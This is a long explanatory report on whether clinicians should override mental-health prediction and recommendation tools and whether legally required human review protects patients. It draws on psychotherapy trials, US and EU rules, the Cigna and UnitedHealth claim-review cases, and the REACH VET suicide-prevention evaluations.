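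Psychiatrists often have information that the tool lacks. This is less true in forensic assessment, where the assessor usually interviews the person and enters what she learns into the instrument, so the score already contains much of what she knows. But a suicide-risk model that uses only health records can't take into account that a patient bought a gun last week or that his estranged daughter has come home. A clinician may learn these things by asking, although patients can hide their intentions.

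A rating can also change the outcome it predicts. If an assessor raises a man's risk level, he may get closer supervision that keeps him from reoffending, which would make the override look wrong. Closer supervision could also uncover offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the override would then look right. In mental health care, the whole purpose of acting on a flag is usually to prevent the predicted outcome, so this problem is probably worse there.

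### A randomised trial of treatment recommendations

Psychotherapy trials come closer to ordinary clinical work. In *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021) tested a recommendation tool in four National Health Service therapy services in northern England. They randomly assigned 30 clinicians to use either the tool or the usual guidelines in initial assessments. The clinicians assessed 951 patients who went on to have treatment.

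Under the usual system, stepped care, most patients begin with up to eight half-hour sessions of guided self-help or a similar low-intensity treatment. Those who are still unwell then move to longer psychotherapy. The tool used patients' symptoms, personality traits, employment status and other details to estimate their chance of recovery. It recommended going straight to psychotherapy for patients with a poor outlook and for those whose conditions called for it under national guidelines. The clinician and patient discussed the recommendation and could choose a different treatment.

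Among patients who began with significant depression, 52.3% in the tool group improved substantially and no longer scored in that range at their last session, compared with 45.1% in the stepped-care group (odds ratio 1.40, 95% CI 1.04 to 1.87). Because the researchers assigned clinicians at random, the tool probably caused some of the difference.

Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may have helped simply by sending more patients to psychotherapy, rather than by better matching patients to treatments. In the tool group, 56.9% of patients received psychotherapy, compared with 29.1% in the other group. The researchers had expected patients with a poor outlook to benefit most, but the improvement was statistically significant only among the other patients.

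Clinicians followed the tool's recommendation for 523 of 583 patients (89.7%) and departed from it for the other 60. In the group whose clinicians never saw the recommendations, 63.3% of decisions matched what the tool would have advised, so seeing the recommendations apparently changed many decisions. But the trial had no group in which clinicians had to follow every recommendation, so it can't show whether the 60 departures helped or harmed patients.

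Even adding a third group of that kind would probably not have settled the matter. If overriding the tool raised or lowered those 60 patients' chance of improvement by 20 percentage points, the rate for all 583 would change by only about two points, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

### Therapists who followed the advice and therapists who did not

*Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* describes the Trier Treatment Navigator, a tool from the University of Trier in Germany that estimates each patient's risk of dropping out, helps therapists choose a treatment strategy and tracks progress from session to session. Therapists may follow its recommendations or overrule them.

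*Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017) describes plans for a trial with 423 patients. The finished trial randomised 538 pairs of therapists and patients, 335 of which had access to a system that recommended focusing the first ten sessions on problem-solving, motivation or a mixture of the two. The system also gave therapists feedback on patients' progress and extra tools for patients at risk of treatment failure.

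The feedback had no significant overall effect on outcomes. But patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions did about 0.3 standard deviations better than patients whose therapists did not. If outcomes were roughly normally distributed, the average patient in the first group did better than about 62% of patients in the second.

*Personalization of Treatment for Patients with Childhood-Abuse-Related Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* describes this as an improvement in outcomes when therapists followed the recommendations. This wording suggests that following them caused the improvement. But therapists chose whether to follow the recommendations rather than being randomly assigned to do so, and the reasons for their choices may also have affected how patients did (confounding).

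An invented example shows how large the effect of confounding can be. Suppose 70% of patients with straightforward problems improve and 40% of patients with complicated problems improve, whether or not their therapists follow the advice. Therapists follow it for 80 of 100 patients with straightforward problems and 40 of 100 with complicated ones. Of the 120 patients whose therapists followed the advice, 72 (60%) improve, compared with 38 (47.5%) of the other 80, so the advice appears to help one patient in eight even though it has no effect.

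Differences between therapists could do the same. In the Trier trial, therapists' attitudes and confidence were associated with their patients' outcomes, and those traits may also affect whether a therapist takes advice from a computer.

Confounding can also make good overrides look bad. Suppose the navigator recommends problem-solving for a man whose wife has just died. His therapist sees that he can barely get out of bed, so she spends the first sessions on his grief instead. He does worse than most patients, but he might have dropped out if she had followed the recommendation. In a comparison of outcomes, her override would look like a mistake. So the Trier result neither shows that therapists were wrong to depart from the advice nor supports leaving them free to do so.

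### Which overrides have support

An override is easiest to defend when, as in Meehl's example, the clinician knows a fact the tool lacked, can be sure of it, and has good reason to think it changes the answer. Choosing sertraline for Marta because of her heart disease would qualify, as would correcting a plain mistake in the data, such as a suicide attempt that a clerk entered in the wrong patient's record.

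This support comes mostly from reasoning, because the published forensic results pool overrides based on new facts with all the others and so can't show whether those overrides did better. The results do give reason to distrust overrides that only add weight to something the tool has already counted. A clinician overruling a risk score because of a patient's past admissions should first check whether the score includes them.

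Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians should need strong evidence to override a formula. If a tool choosing between two answers is right nine times out of ten, a new fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the tool is wrong as when it is right. This assumes that neither kind of error is much more harmful than the other. A hip cast easily meets this threshold, but a vague feeling that a patient will be fine does not.

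If missing a risk does more harm than a false alarm, extra caution can be justified even when it lowers accuracy. But a service that wants more caution can lower the tool's threshold for everyone. If it leaves the decision to individual clinicians, some patients may get more caution than others for no good reason. In the Ontario study, the use of overrides varied with the person's gender and race as well as the offence, though real differences between cases could partly explain this.

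Some departures have nothing to do with prediction. If a patient turns down the recommended psychotherapy because she can't take time off work, the clinician can respect her choice without thinking the tool was wrong. Some of the 60 departures in the English trial may have been like this. A service that counts such departures as errors by the clinician or the tool will misjudge both.

If clinicians repeatedly record the same decisive fact as their reason for overriding the tool, it is no longer a rare exception. Developers can then add it to the tool and test whether predictions improve. Grove and Meehl recommend this for information that clinicians say they have used to beat a formula.

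## What must a legally required reviewer do?

Laws that require a person to review a tool's output usually specify who must review it, but seldom how thoroughly. None of the four texts compared below sets a minimum time per case or protects a reviewer who disagrees with the tool. Reporting on one large US health insurer suggests that doctors can sign off on decisions without examining the cases, although the insurer disputes this and no trial has tested it.

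### Four rules compared

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* covers AI in therapy. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text) covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out when software for clinicians counts as a medical device. California's SB 1120 restricts how health insurers use software, and the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains what insurers must do.

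| Rule | Output under review | Reviewer | Before or after it takes effect | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | AI-generated therapy recommendations and treatment plans | A licensed professional other than a physician | Apparently before, since the plan needs approval | Not specified | Approve or refuse |
| EU Article 14 | Output of a high-risk system | People assigned to oversee it | While the system is in use | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Disregard, override, reverse or stop |
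| FDA guidance | Recommendations from software outside the device rules | The health professional using it | Before the clinical decision | The basis for the recommendation | Decide independently |
| California SB 1120 | Denials, delays and changes based on medical necessity | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Before the insurer decides, even if the patient has already had the treatment | The tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances | Make the decision |

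### Illinois: approval of treatment plans

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 1 August 2025. It lets therapists use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as preparing therapy notes or organising referrals. If the software records or transcribes a session, the patient must first receive written notice of the software's purpose and give written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

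A licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. These uses are unlawful even if the professional reviews them, so a therapist who read every transcript still could not let a chatbot counsel a client. However, AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans if the professional reviews and approves them.

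It is unclear whether these categories cover some mental health tools. Software that infers distress from a client's face seems to be barred, even if the therapist checks its output carefully. A suicide-risk model predicts an event from health records, which may not count as detecting a mental state, but a regulator could decide that it does.

The definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the duty to review treatment plans would not apply to Dr Osei. It would apply to a psychologist or an advanced practice psychiatric nurse using similar software in the same clinic.

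The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. But the Act doesn't define "review", so a therapist who approved a plan after glancing at it for two seconds could claim to have complied. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) lists protecting behavioural health workers' jobs as one of the law's benefits, alongside protecting patients. Requiring a signature might protect jobs even if reviewers caught few errors.

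### The European Union: the ability to override

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. A high-risk system must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Article doesn't require anyone to check every output, except in some remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement for a suicide-risk flag or a drug recommendation.

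The Act as adopted in 2024 classed software as high-risk if an outside body had to assess it as a medical device, or if it triaged patients in emergency care. A hospital's suicide-risk model or a tool that ranks antidepressants would probably have qualified, while software that only formats a clinician's notes probably would not. These duties do not apply yet because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

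Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Developers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

Awareness may not be enough. In the trial in Pakistan described earlier, all the physicians had AI training, yet flawed advice still led to much lower scores than sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training did not remove the problem.

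Some of the likely causes are also outside the developer's control. A developer can make a warning easier to see, but the hospital decides how many patients a psychiatrist must see in an afternoon. Article 14 allows for this by letting developers build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to take. A developer could specify a maximum caseload, for example, although the Article doesn't require one.

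### The FDA's test of independent review

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's judgement without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

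The FDA's nonbinding guidance applies this last test to a ranked list of depression treatments. In its example, software compares a patient's diagnosis and demographic details with outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The clinician has time to assess the studies and can see which parts of the patient's record the software used. The software still fails the test because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show other considerations such as the warnings on each drug's label.

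A similar list of cancer drugs passes the test because it includes all of these. The depression software fails, so the FDA still regulates it as a device, but failing does not ban it.

Showing label warnings could help in a case like Marta's. If a warning about heart disease appeared beside venlafaxine, Osei might ask Marta about her heart even though the software couldn't read the scanned letter. The guidance also recommends telling clinicians when expected information is missing.

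Urgent uses fail the test because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against some software that predicts cardiovascular events, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted one in the next 24 hours. By analogy, software that warns that a patient may attempt suicide tonight would probably be a device. A 30-day prediction like Vanderbilt's is harder to classify.

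The guidance also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, although the studies of time pressure mentioned earlier had mixed results.

Software that gives one recommendation would ordinarily count as directing the clinician. But under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That seems sensible, because doctors in the intensive-care trial did better with a single recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid.

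The FDA's test requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for the advice, but not that anyone actually does. Prescribers in the antidepressant experiment had time to read the explanations, but the explanations did not protect them from wrong recommendations. Full study reports would give a careful psychiatrist more to check, but a busy one might never open them.

### Cigna's claim reviews

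Insurers also use software to decide whether care is medically necessary under their clinical criteria. Many states already require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum examined a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna accepts it. If there is no match, a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director signs the denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one described clearing 50 in ten seconds.

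Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the director would have had less than ten seconds for each.

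Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after the patient has received the service, so they affect payment and do not deny care. The examples in the reporting were blood and nerve tests, so this is evidence about general medical claims, not mental health care.

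Patients then sued Cigna. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) repeats the 1.2-second figure, but only as part of the plaintiffs' allegations. A Cigna medical officer stated that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary, so the court accepted the statement and ruled that they could not sue over the use of the system.

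The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The rest of the case continued. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In an earlier motion, Cigna said the lawsuits rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how the process works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

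By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and the twentieth therapy session

The UnitedHealth case concerns mental health care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary United Behavioral Health used a program called ALERT to find unusual patterns in claims for outpatient treatment. Manatt's *Mental Health Parity Update* reports that the US Department of Labor and New York's attorney general alleged in lawsuits that more than 20 psychotherapy visits in six months triggered a review by a "care advocate". The Kennedy Forum's *A Breakdown of UnitedHealthcare’s Recent Parity Settlements* quotes the two agencies' claim that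 the thresholds were arbitrary and often led to denials when therapists could not justify continued treatment.

Someone who attends therapy every week has about 26 sessions in six months. A threshold of 20 would therefore catch any patient who kept weekly appointments, however ill they were.

Unlike the alleged practice at Cigna, ALERT did involve a person looking into the case. The agencies objected to what triggered that review. They also argued that ALERT was stricter with mental health patients than United's programs were with patients receiving comparable medical care, which federal law on equal coverage does not allow. A human reviewer may do little to protect patients if the rule that triggers the review is unsound and the therapist has to prove it wrong.

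New York's attorney general filed and settled the state's complaint on 11 August 2021. United Behavioral Health denied the allegations, according to UnitedHealthcare's *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information*. PsychiatryOnline's *UBH to Reimburse Beneficiaries, Pay Penalties* (2021) reports payments of $13.6 million to patients and about $2.1 million in penalties. These sums also covered complaints about reduced payments to therapists, so they do not measure the harm done by ALERT. United agreed to stop using ALERT for psychotherapy in New York and not to introduce a similar program until at least 2023, according to the mental health association MHANYS (2021).

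A ProPublica investigation republished by DCReport (2024) says the program was "deemed illegal in three states" by the end of 2021. That wording suggests court rulings, but the New York case ended in a settlement. Becker's Behavioral Health's *UnitedHealth mental health policies put patient care at risk* describes the California and Massachusetts outcomes as settlements too.

ProPublica alleges that United has since rebranded ALERT. According to DCReport, United's subsidiary Optum flags patients who have more than 30 sessions in eight months, which would again include anyone attending weekly. Company documents described by Becker's Behavioral Health show that care managers phone the therapists of heavy users of therapy in about 20 state Medicaid programs, which insure people on low incomes. Some therapists told ProPublica they felt the reviews were meant to discourage necessary care.

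### What SB 1120 adds

California required qualified human reviewers before it passed SB 1120. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* describes existing law under which a competent licensed professional may approve, change, delay or deny a request for care. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on an older California provision of this kind.

Under the new law, the software must also take into account the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the treating clinician has described and other relevant information in the record. It may not rely solely on data about groups of people, and it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer must periodically review the software's performance and open the software to state inspection.

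A tool that only matched procedure codes to diagnosis codes would seem to fail the requirement to use individual information. A tool that flagged therapy solely because of the number of sessions would seem to fail it too, if the tool was deciding whether the patient needed more. These are interpretations of the law, not rulings on either company.

The restriction applies to denials, delays and changes, so an insurer could still let software approve a claim automatically. This makes sense because reviewers are scarce and a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment or with a large bill, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

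The regulator's guidance does not specify what the reviewer must read or for how long. A licensed doctor who signed denials in batches would be qualified to make the decision, so a regulator would have to show that the software had in effect made it. Maryland's insurance regulator took a similar view of Cigna's PxDx software. It told ProPublica that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law. The statement was not a finding that Cigna had broken the law.

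### What separates a review from a formality

A reviewer corrects an error only by examining the case, recognising the error and changing the result. Let *e* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer properly examines, *r* the share of those in which she recognises the error, and *x* the share of recognised errors that she goes on to correct. The share of wrong outputs she corrects, called *c* in the previous section, is then

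c = e × r × x.

Suppose a reviewer properly examines 80% of the wrong outputs, recognises the error in 70% of those and acts on half of the errors she recognises. She corrects 28% of the wrong outputs (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5), and would correct none if any of the three shares were zero. Giving her enough time to examine every case would raise the figure only to 35%, because she would still miss 30% of the errors and fail to act on half of those she recognised.

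**Time per case** mainly affects *e*. Four minutes may be too short for some decisions. A ProPublica article on Cigna, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, reports that dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes as the handling time for a request to approve care in advance. A reviewer named Day recalled medical directors complaining that they could not do the cases well in that time.

A service can estimate how long reviews take by timing a few careful clinicians as they review a sample of cases. In the hypothetical referral service described earlier, checking a suggestion takes five minutes, so 400 referrals a month need about 33 hours. If the manager allows ten hours, reviewers have an average of 90 seconds for each referral.

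**Access to the record** affects *r*. A reviewer who sees only the codes the software used can check how the software matched them, but not whether they describe the patient correctly. To check that, the reviewer needs information the tool may have missed, such as Marta's scanned letter or a conversation with her.

A reviewer with full access to a patient's record may still ask the wrong question. In one case ProPublica reported, Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had looked for an earlier deficiency when the question was whether the test was necessary. One case can't show that outside reviewers are generally more accurate.

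**Authority** affects *x*. The reviewer must be able to change the result in time, not just comment on it. An insurer can repay a wrongly denied claim months later, but a review after an involuntary admission can only release the patient, not undo the days already spent on the ward.

**The penalty for disagreeing** also affects *x*. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. A reviewer measured this way can be worse off for disagreeing even if nobody disciplines her. If confirming an output takes one click and reversing it takes five minutes of typing, every reversal puts her further behind. An employer could remove this penalty by allowing the same time for either decision and leaving reversals out of performance ratings.

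A service can check whether review is only a formality by counting how often reviewers reverse the tool's output. If a tool is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases and reviewers correct 40% of its errors, they should reverse about 80 wrong outputs. A total of zero would mean that the tool was almost perfect or that the reviewers were not doing their job. But a total near 80 would be weak evidence that reviewers were catching errors, because it would also include arbitrary overrides like Dr Berg's.

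Appeals are a weaker check because they reveal only the errors that patients contest. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to a company document seen by ProPublica. If people appealed wrong denials at the same rate, 95 of every 100 would go unchallenged.

### Who is liable for a missed error?

Suppose a clinic in Illinois uses AI to draft treatment plans. Ms Carr, a clinical social worker, has two minutes to approve each one and can't open records from other hospitals. She approves a plan with no safety measures for a client who attempted suicide the year before, and the client makes another attempt. Carr missed the error, but the clinic set her workload and the developer built software that did not warn her about the missing records.

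The Illinois Act requires Carr to keep "full responsibility" for the software's output. It is less clear what that means for the injured client. The Act's penalties go to the state, and Carr may not have broken the Act, since she reviewed and approved the plan. When setting a penalty, the department must take account of the circumstances, which could include her working conditions.

The client might instead sue for negligence. Courts generally ask whether the professional acted with reasonable care, so Carr could not simply blame the software. The client might also argue that the clinic was negligent in giving Carr two minutes, or that the developer sold a defective product. The outcome would depend on the state's law and on what each party knew.

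There is a reasonable case for holding the reviewer responsible. She is the last person who can stop the error, and the client can easily identify her. If nobody at the clinic were answerable for an approval, reviewers would have less reason to read the plans. But Carr can't give herself more time or better records. If she alone is liable, the clinic can save money by rushing her, and she might order unnecessary assessments to protect herself.

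Making each party liable for what it controls would be fairer, and probably safer for patients. Carr would answer for ignoring a warning that she had the time and information to assess. The clinic would answer for her workload and access to records, and the developer for known faults and missing warnings. This would require records of what Carr saw, how long she had and whether she had complained about the workload. Without them, the clinic could point to her signature as proof of a proper review.

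The insurance cases mostly target the organisation. The California plaintiffs are suing Cigna, not the doctors who signed the denials. They allege that Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and that the company broke that promise. If they win, an insurer could be liable for a review that did not match what it promised, even if a qualified doctor signed every decision.

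The paper on no-fault compensation mentioned earlier instead favours compensating patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was negligent. Carr's client would not have to work out whether the therapist, the clinic or the developer was to blame. But the clinic would have less to fear from a lawsuit, so a regulator would need another way to make it give Carr more than two minutes.

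## Does required review prevent harm to patients?

A limited search found no study in mental health care that directly tested whether required review prevents harm to patients. Such a study would give two groups of patients the same tool, require clinicians to review its output for only one group, and compare patient outcomes. In the US veterans' programme REACH VET, which requires review, flagged patients had fewer documented suicide attempts, but evaluators found no detectable change in suicides. The closest to a direct test is a randomised trial among veterans taking opioids, in which required case reviews were associated with fewer deaths overall but more deaths in one group of patients.

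### The missing comparison

Suppose a referral service runs 40 clinics and uses a tool to suggest how long each patient should wait. In 20 clinics, a clinician must read each patient's referral letter before the suggested waiting time takes effect. In the other 20, it takes effect without this review. After a year, researchers count how many patients in each group attempted suicide or needed emergency care while they waited. Both groups have the tool, so any difference beyond chance would come from the review. If the second group had no tool, the researchers could not separate the effect of the review from the effect of the tool.

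A risk flag has no effect until a clinician acts on it, so it needs a slightly different comparison, between clinicians who must respond to a flag and clinicians who may ignore it. In the neurology alert trial, both groups received the flag, but neither had to respond to it, and the trial was too small to measure harm.

Required review might protect patients by catching the tool's mistakes or by getting patients more attention. Most of the evidence below is about extra attention. Laws like the one in Illinois depend on reviewers catching mistakes, so even a successful outreach programme would support those laws only indirectly.

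### What REACH VET requires

The monthly flag goes to patients with the top 0.1% of risk scores at each facility. A coordinator there opens a dashboard, finds the right clinician for each flagged patient and gives that clinician the patient's name. The clinician must re-evaluate the patient's care, consider changes such as closer monitoring or a safety plan (a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call), contact the patient and document all of this.

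Because the cut-off is local, a veteran could be flagged at one hospital and missed at another with the same score.

The requirement took time to become routine. The table uses completion rates from McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The last row is calculated from the share of patients whom staff tried to contact and the share of those attempts that succeeded.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
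|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Staff reached the patient | 32% | 61% | 88% |

These figures show that a large health system can get clinicians to complete a required review. Clinicians record the re-evaluation by filling in a standard note, so the figures don't measure how carefully they did it.

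### Fewer documented attempts

Patients often enter the top tier after a crisis, so many would improve over the following months even without a programme. To account for this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) used a "triple differences" design in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. They compared each patient's six months after entering the tier with the six months before, and did the same for patients in the next tier down (in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%), whom the programme did not flag. They then ran the algorithm on records from March 2014 to December 2015, before the programme began, and repeated both comparisons.

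The study covered 173,313 people. The programme flagged 40,816 of them between March 2017 and December 2018, and would have flagged another 36,604 in the earlier period. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During the programme | −10 | −4 | −6 |

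Attempts fell by 10 points among flagged patients, but they had also fallen by 7 points among similar patients when there was no programme. Subtracting the changes in the next tier as well leaves a difference of 2 points. McCarthy and colleagues estimated this difference at 5 points after adjusting for age and sex (−0.05, 95% CI −0.06 to −0.03).

The paper describes this as a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented attempt. The reduction is absolute: 5 percentage points, or 50 fewer patients with a documented attempt for every 1,000 flagged. A reader could easily mistake it for a relative reduction. If 10% of patients would otherwise have made an attempt, a reduction of 5 points would leave 5%, whereas a 5% relative reduction would leave 9.5%.

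Adjusting for age and sex more than doubled the estimate, which is odd because the flagged groups in the two periods were so similar. Their mean ages were 49.8 and 49.4 years, and about 93% and 94% were men. Adjustment also doubled the estimate for new safety plans, from 4 points to 8. The way the statistical model converts its results into absolute differences may be responsible, but that is a guess. The unadjusted figure of 2 points is safer to rely on, and it would still be a worthwhile benefit if the programme caused it.

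Attributing the change to the programme assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed in step. McCarthy and colleagues checked this assumption against earlier trends and found small but statistically significant departures from it for every outcome except those about appointments. The data on attempts also came from reports by local staff. Closer contact with flagged patients probably led staff to learn of more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit. But McCarthy notes that site reports capture only about one in three suicides among veterans in the system's care. If reports of attempts are similarly incomplete, a change in reporting habits could be mistaken for a change in patients' behaviour.

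### Changes in care

Flagged patients completed slightly more outpatient appointments, about 0.3 extra per person over six months, and had about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not change significantly, so the programme did not clearly give people more treatment.

New safety plans are the most direct sign that reviews changed what clinicians did. Among flagged patients who had gone two years without a plan, 16.8% received one within six months, compared with 12.8% of similar patients before the programme. More than four in five still received none, though some may not have needed a plan, and the programme only recommends safety planning. But if a review leads to no visible change in care, there are few ways it could prevent a suicide.

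### No detectable change in suicides

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years. They had 266,246 observations and extended the programme period to June 2021. They examined how much higher the suicide rate was in the flagged tier than in the next tier down, and whether that gap narrowed once the programme began.

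The table gives hazard ratios, which compare rates of death by suicide. The last column divides the ratio during the programme by the ratio before it, so a value below 1 would favour the programme.

| Follow-up | Suicides | Flagged vs next tier, before | Flagged vs next tier, during | Change (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83–1.69) |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94–1.67) |
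| 24 months | 904 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |

None of the changes is statistically significant. The programme also had no significant association with deaths from external causes, which include accidents, or from all causes.

The programme could still save lives, since the 24-month interval includes a 32% reduction in suicides, which would be a major success, as well as a 24% increase. The 12-month interval is less favourable, running from a 6% reduction to a 67% increase, and is some evidence against a large early benefit. But it doesn't establish harm, because chance could explain the result and the two periods may have differed in ways the analysis missed.

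Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference in suicide risk over 12 months would require about 1.4 million patients. They had 247,481 observations with 12 months of follow-up. During the first evaluation, about 4,100 people a month entered the two risk tiers. At that rate, reaching 1.4 million would take more than 25 years.

A benefit of that size would matter to the people affected but would be very hard to detect in the data. Among 30,288 patients flagged between March 2017 and June 2018, 84 died by suicide within six months. A 10% reduction would have meant about eight fewer deaths.

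Fewer attempts do not imply fewer deaths, either. Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and more medically ill than those who survive an attempt, and to use more lethal methods. The programme may be less effective for this group. Alternatively, it may reduce both attempts and deaths, with only attempts being common enough for the reduction to show.

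### A package, compared with ordinary care

Both evaluations compare the combination of a flag, a review and attempted outreach with the care patients received before. If the programme did reduce suicide attempts, the phone call may account for the whole reduction, and the same call might help patients whom clinicians chose without a model. Or the flag alone might have been enough, with clinicians free to respond as they saw fit. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the components separately.

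Officials have made stronger claims than these studies support. According to Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions*, the chief AI officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told a House hearing that REACH VET was reducing suicide attempts. Both evaluations found only an association, and the VA, which runs the programme, carried them out itself.

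A former VA official also told Nextgov that a separate tool, which scans survey answers for signs of crisis, had saved around 5,000 lives. The article gives no comparison group for that figure, and not all veterans who got help after an alert would otherwise have died. About 6,500 veterans die by suicide each year, and Nextgov reports that the number has barely changed since 2008.

### Veterans the programme does not flag

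Even a perfect review can help only the patients the model flags. Based on the 2018 figures given earlier, about 41 veterans a year died by suicide within 30 days of a flag, which is less than 1% of all veterans' suicides. The VA told Nextgov that around 60% of veterans who die by suicide had received no VA health care in the previous two years, so the model has no current records from which to score them.

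The model misses a smaller share of suicides in some groups. Harris and colleagues found that it failed to flag 82.4% of suicides among veterans involved with the criminal justice system, compared with 98.1% overall. Questionnaires also miss many patients who die by suicide. McCarthy reports that, in one analysis, 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on the depression questionnaire's item about self-harm.

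Required review could also harm unflagged patients if it drew staff time away from them. The evaluations would then overstate the programme's benefit, because they use the next tier down as a comparison group. Deaths in that tier show no sign of this, since 0.18% of patients died by suicide within six months before the programme and 0.16% during it, but the difference is too small to be much evidence either way.

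Lowering the cut-off from the top 0.1% to the top 1% would reach more of the people at risk but require ten times as many reviews. A better model could find more of them with the same number of reviews. The VA began using a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model built on data from more than 7 million veterans, with 650 predictors instead of the original 61. It reports that the model identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups.

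The revision also responds to a gap in the original's treatment of women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) notes that the programme had been criticised for this, and Nextgov reports that the new variables include military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. Congress has since encouraged the VA to use predictive modelling to prevent suicide.

Both evaluations tested the original model, not the version now in use. Better predictions would send more of the patients at risk to a reviewer, but they would not make the review itself more effective. The new model's developers used records from 2016 to 2019, and REACH VET was already running for much of that period. If outreach protected some high-risk patients, the new model could underestimate the risk similar patients would face without it.

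### A trial that randomised the requirement

The Veterans Health Administration has another tool, STORM, which estimates the risk of an overdose or suicide-related event in patients prescribed opioid painkillers. In 2018 the agency ordered every hospital to have a team from several disciplines review the care of patients whom STORM's dashboard labelled "very high" risk. The label at first covered the top 1% of risk scores. Hospitals later had to extend the label and the reviews to the top 5%, and those that did so first were chosen at random.

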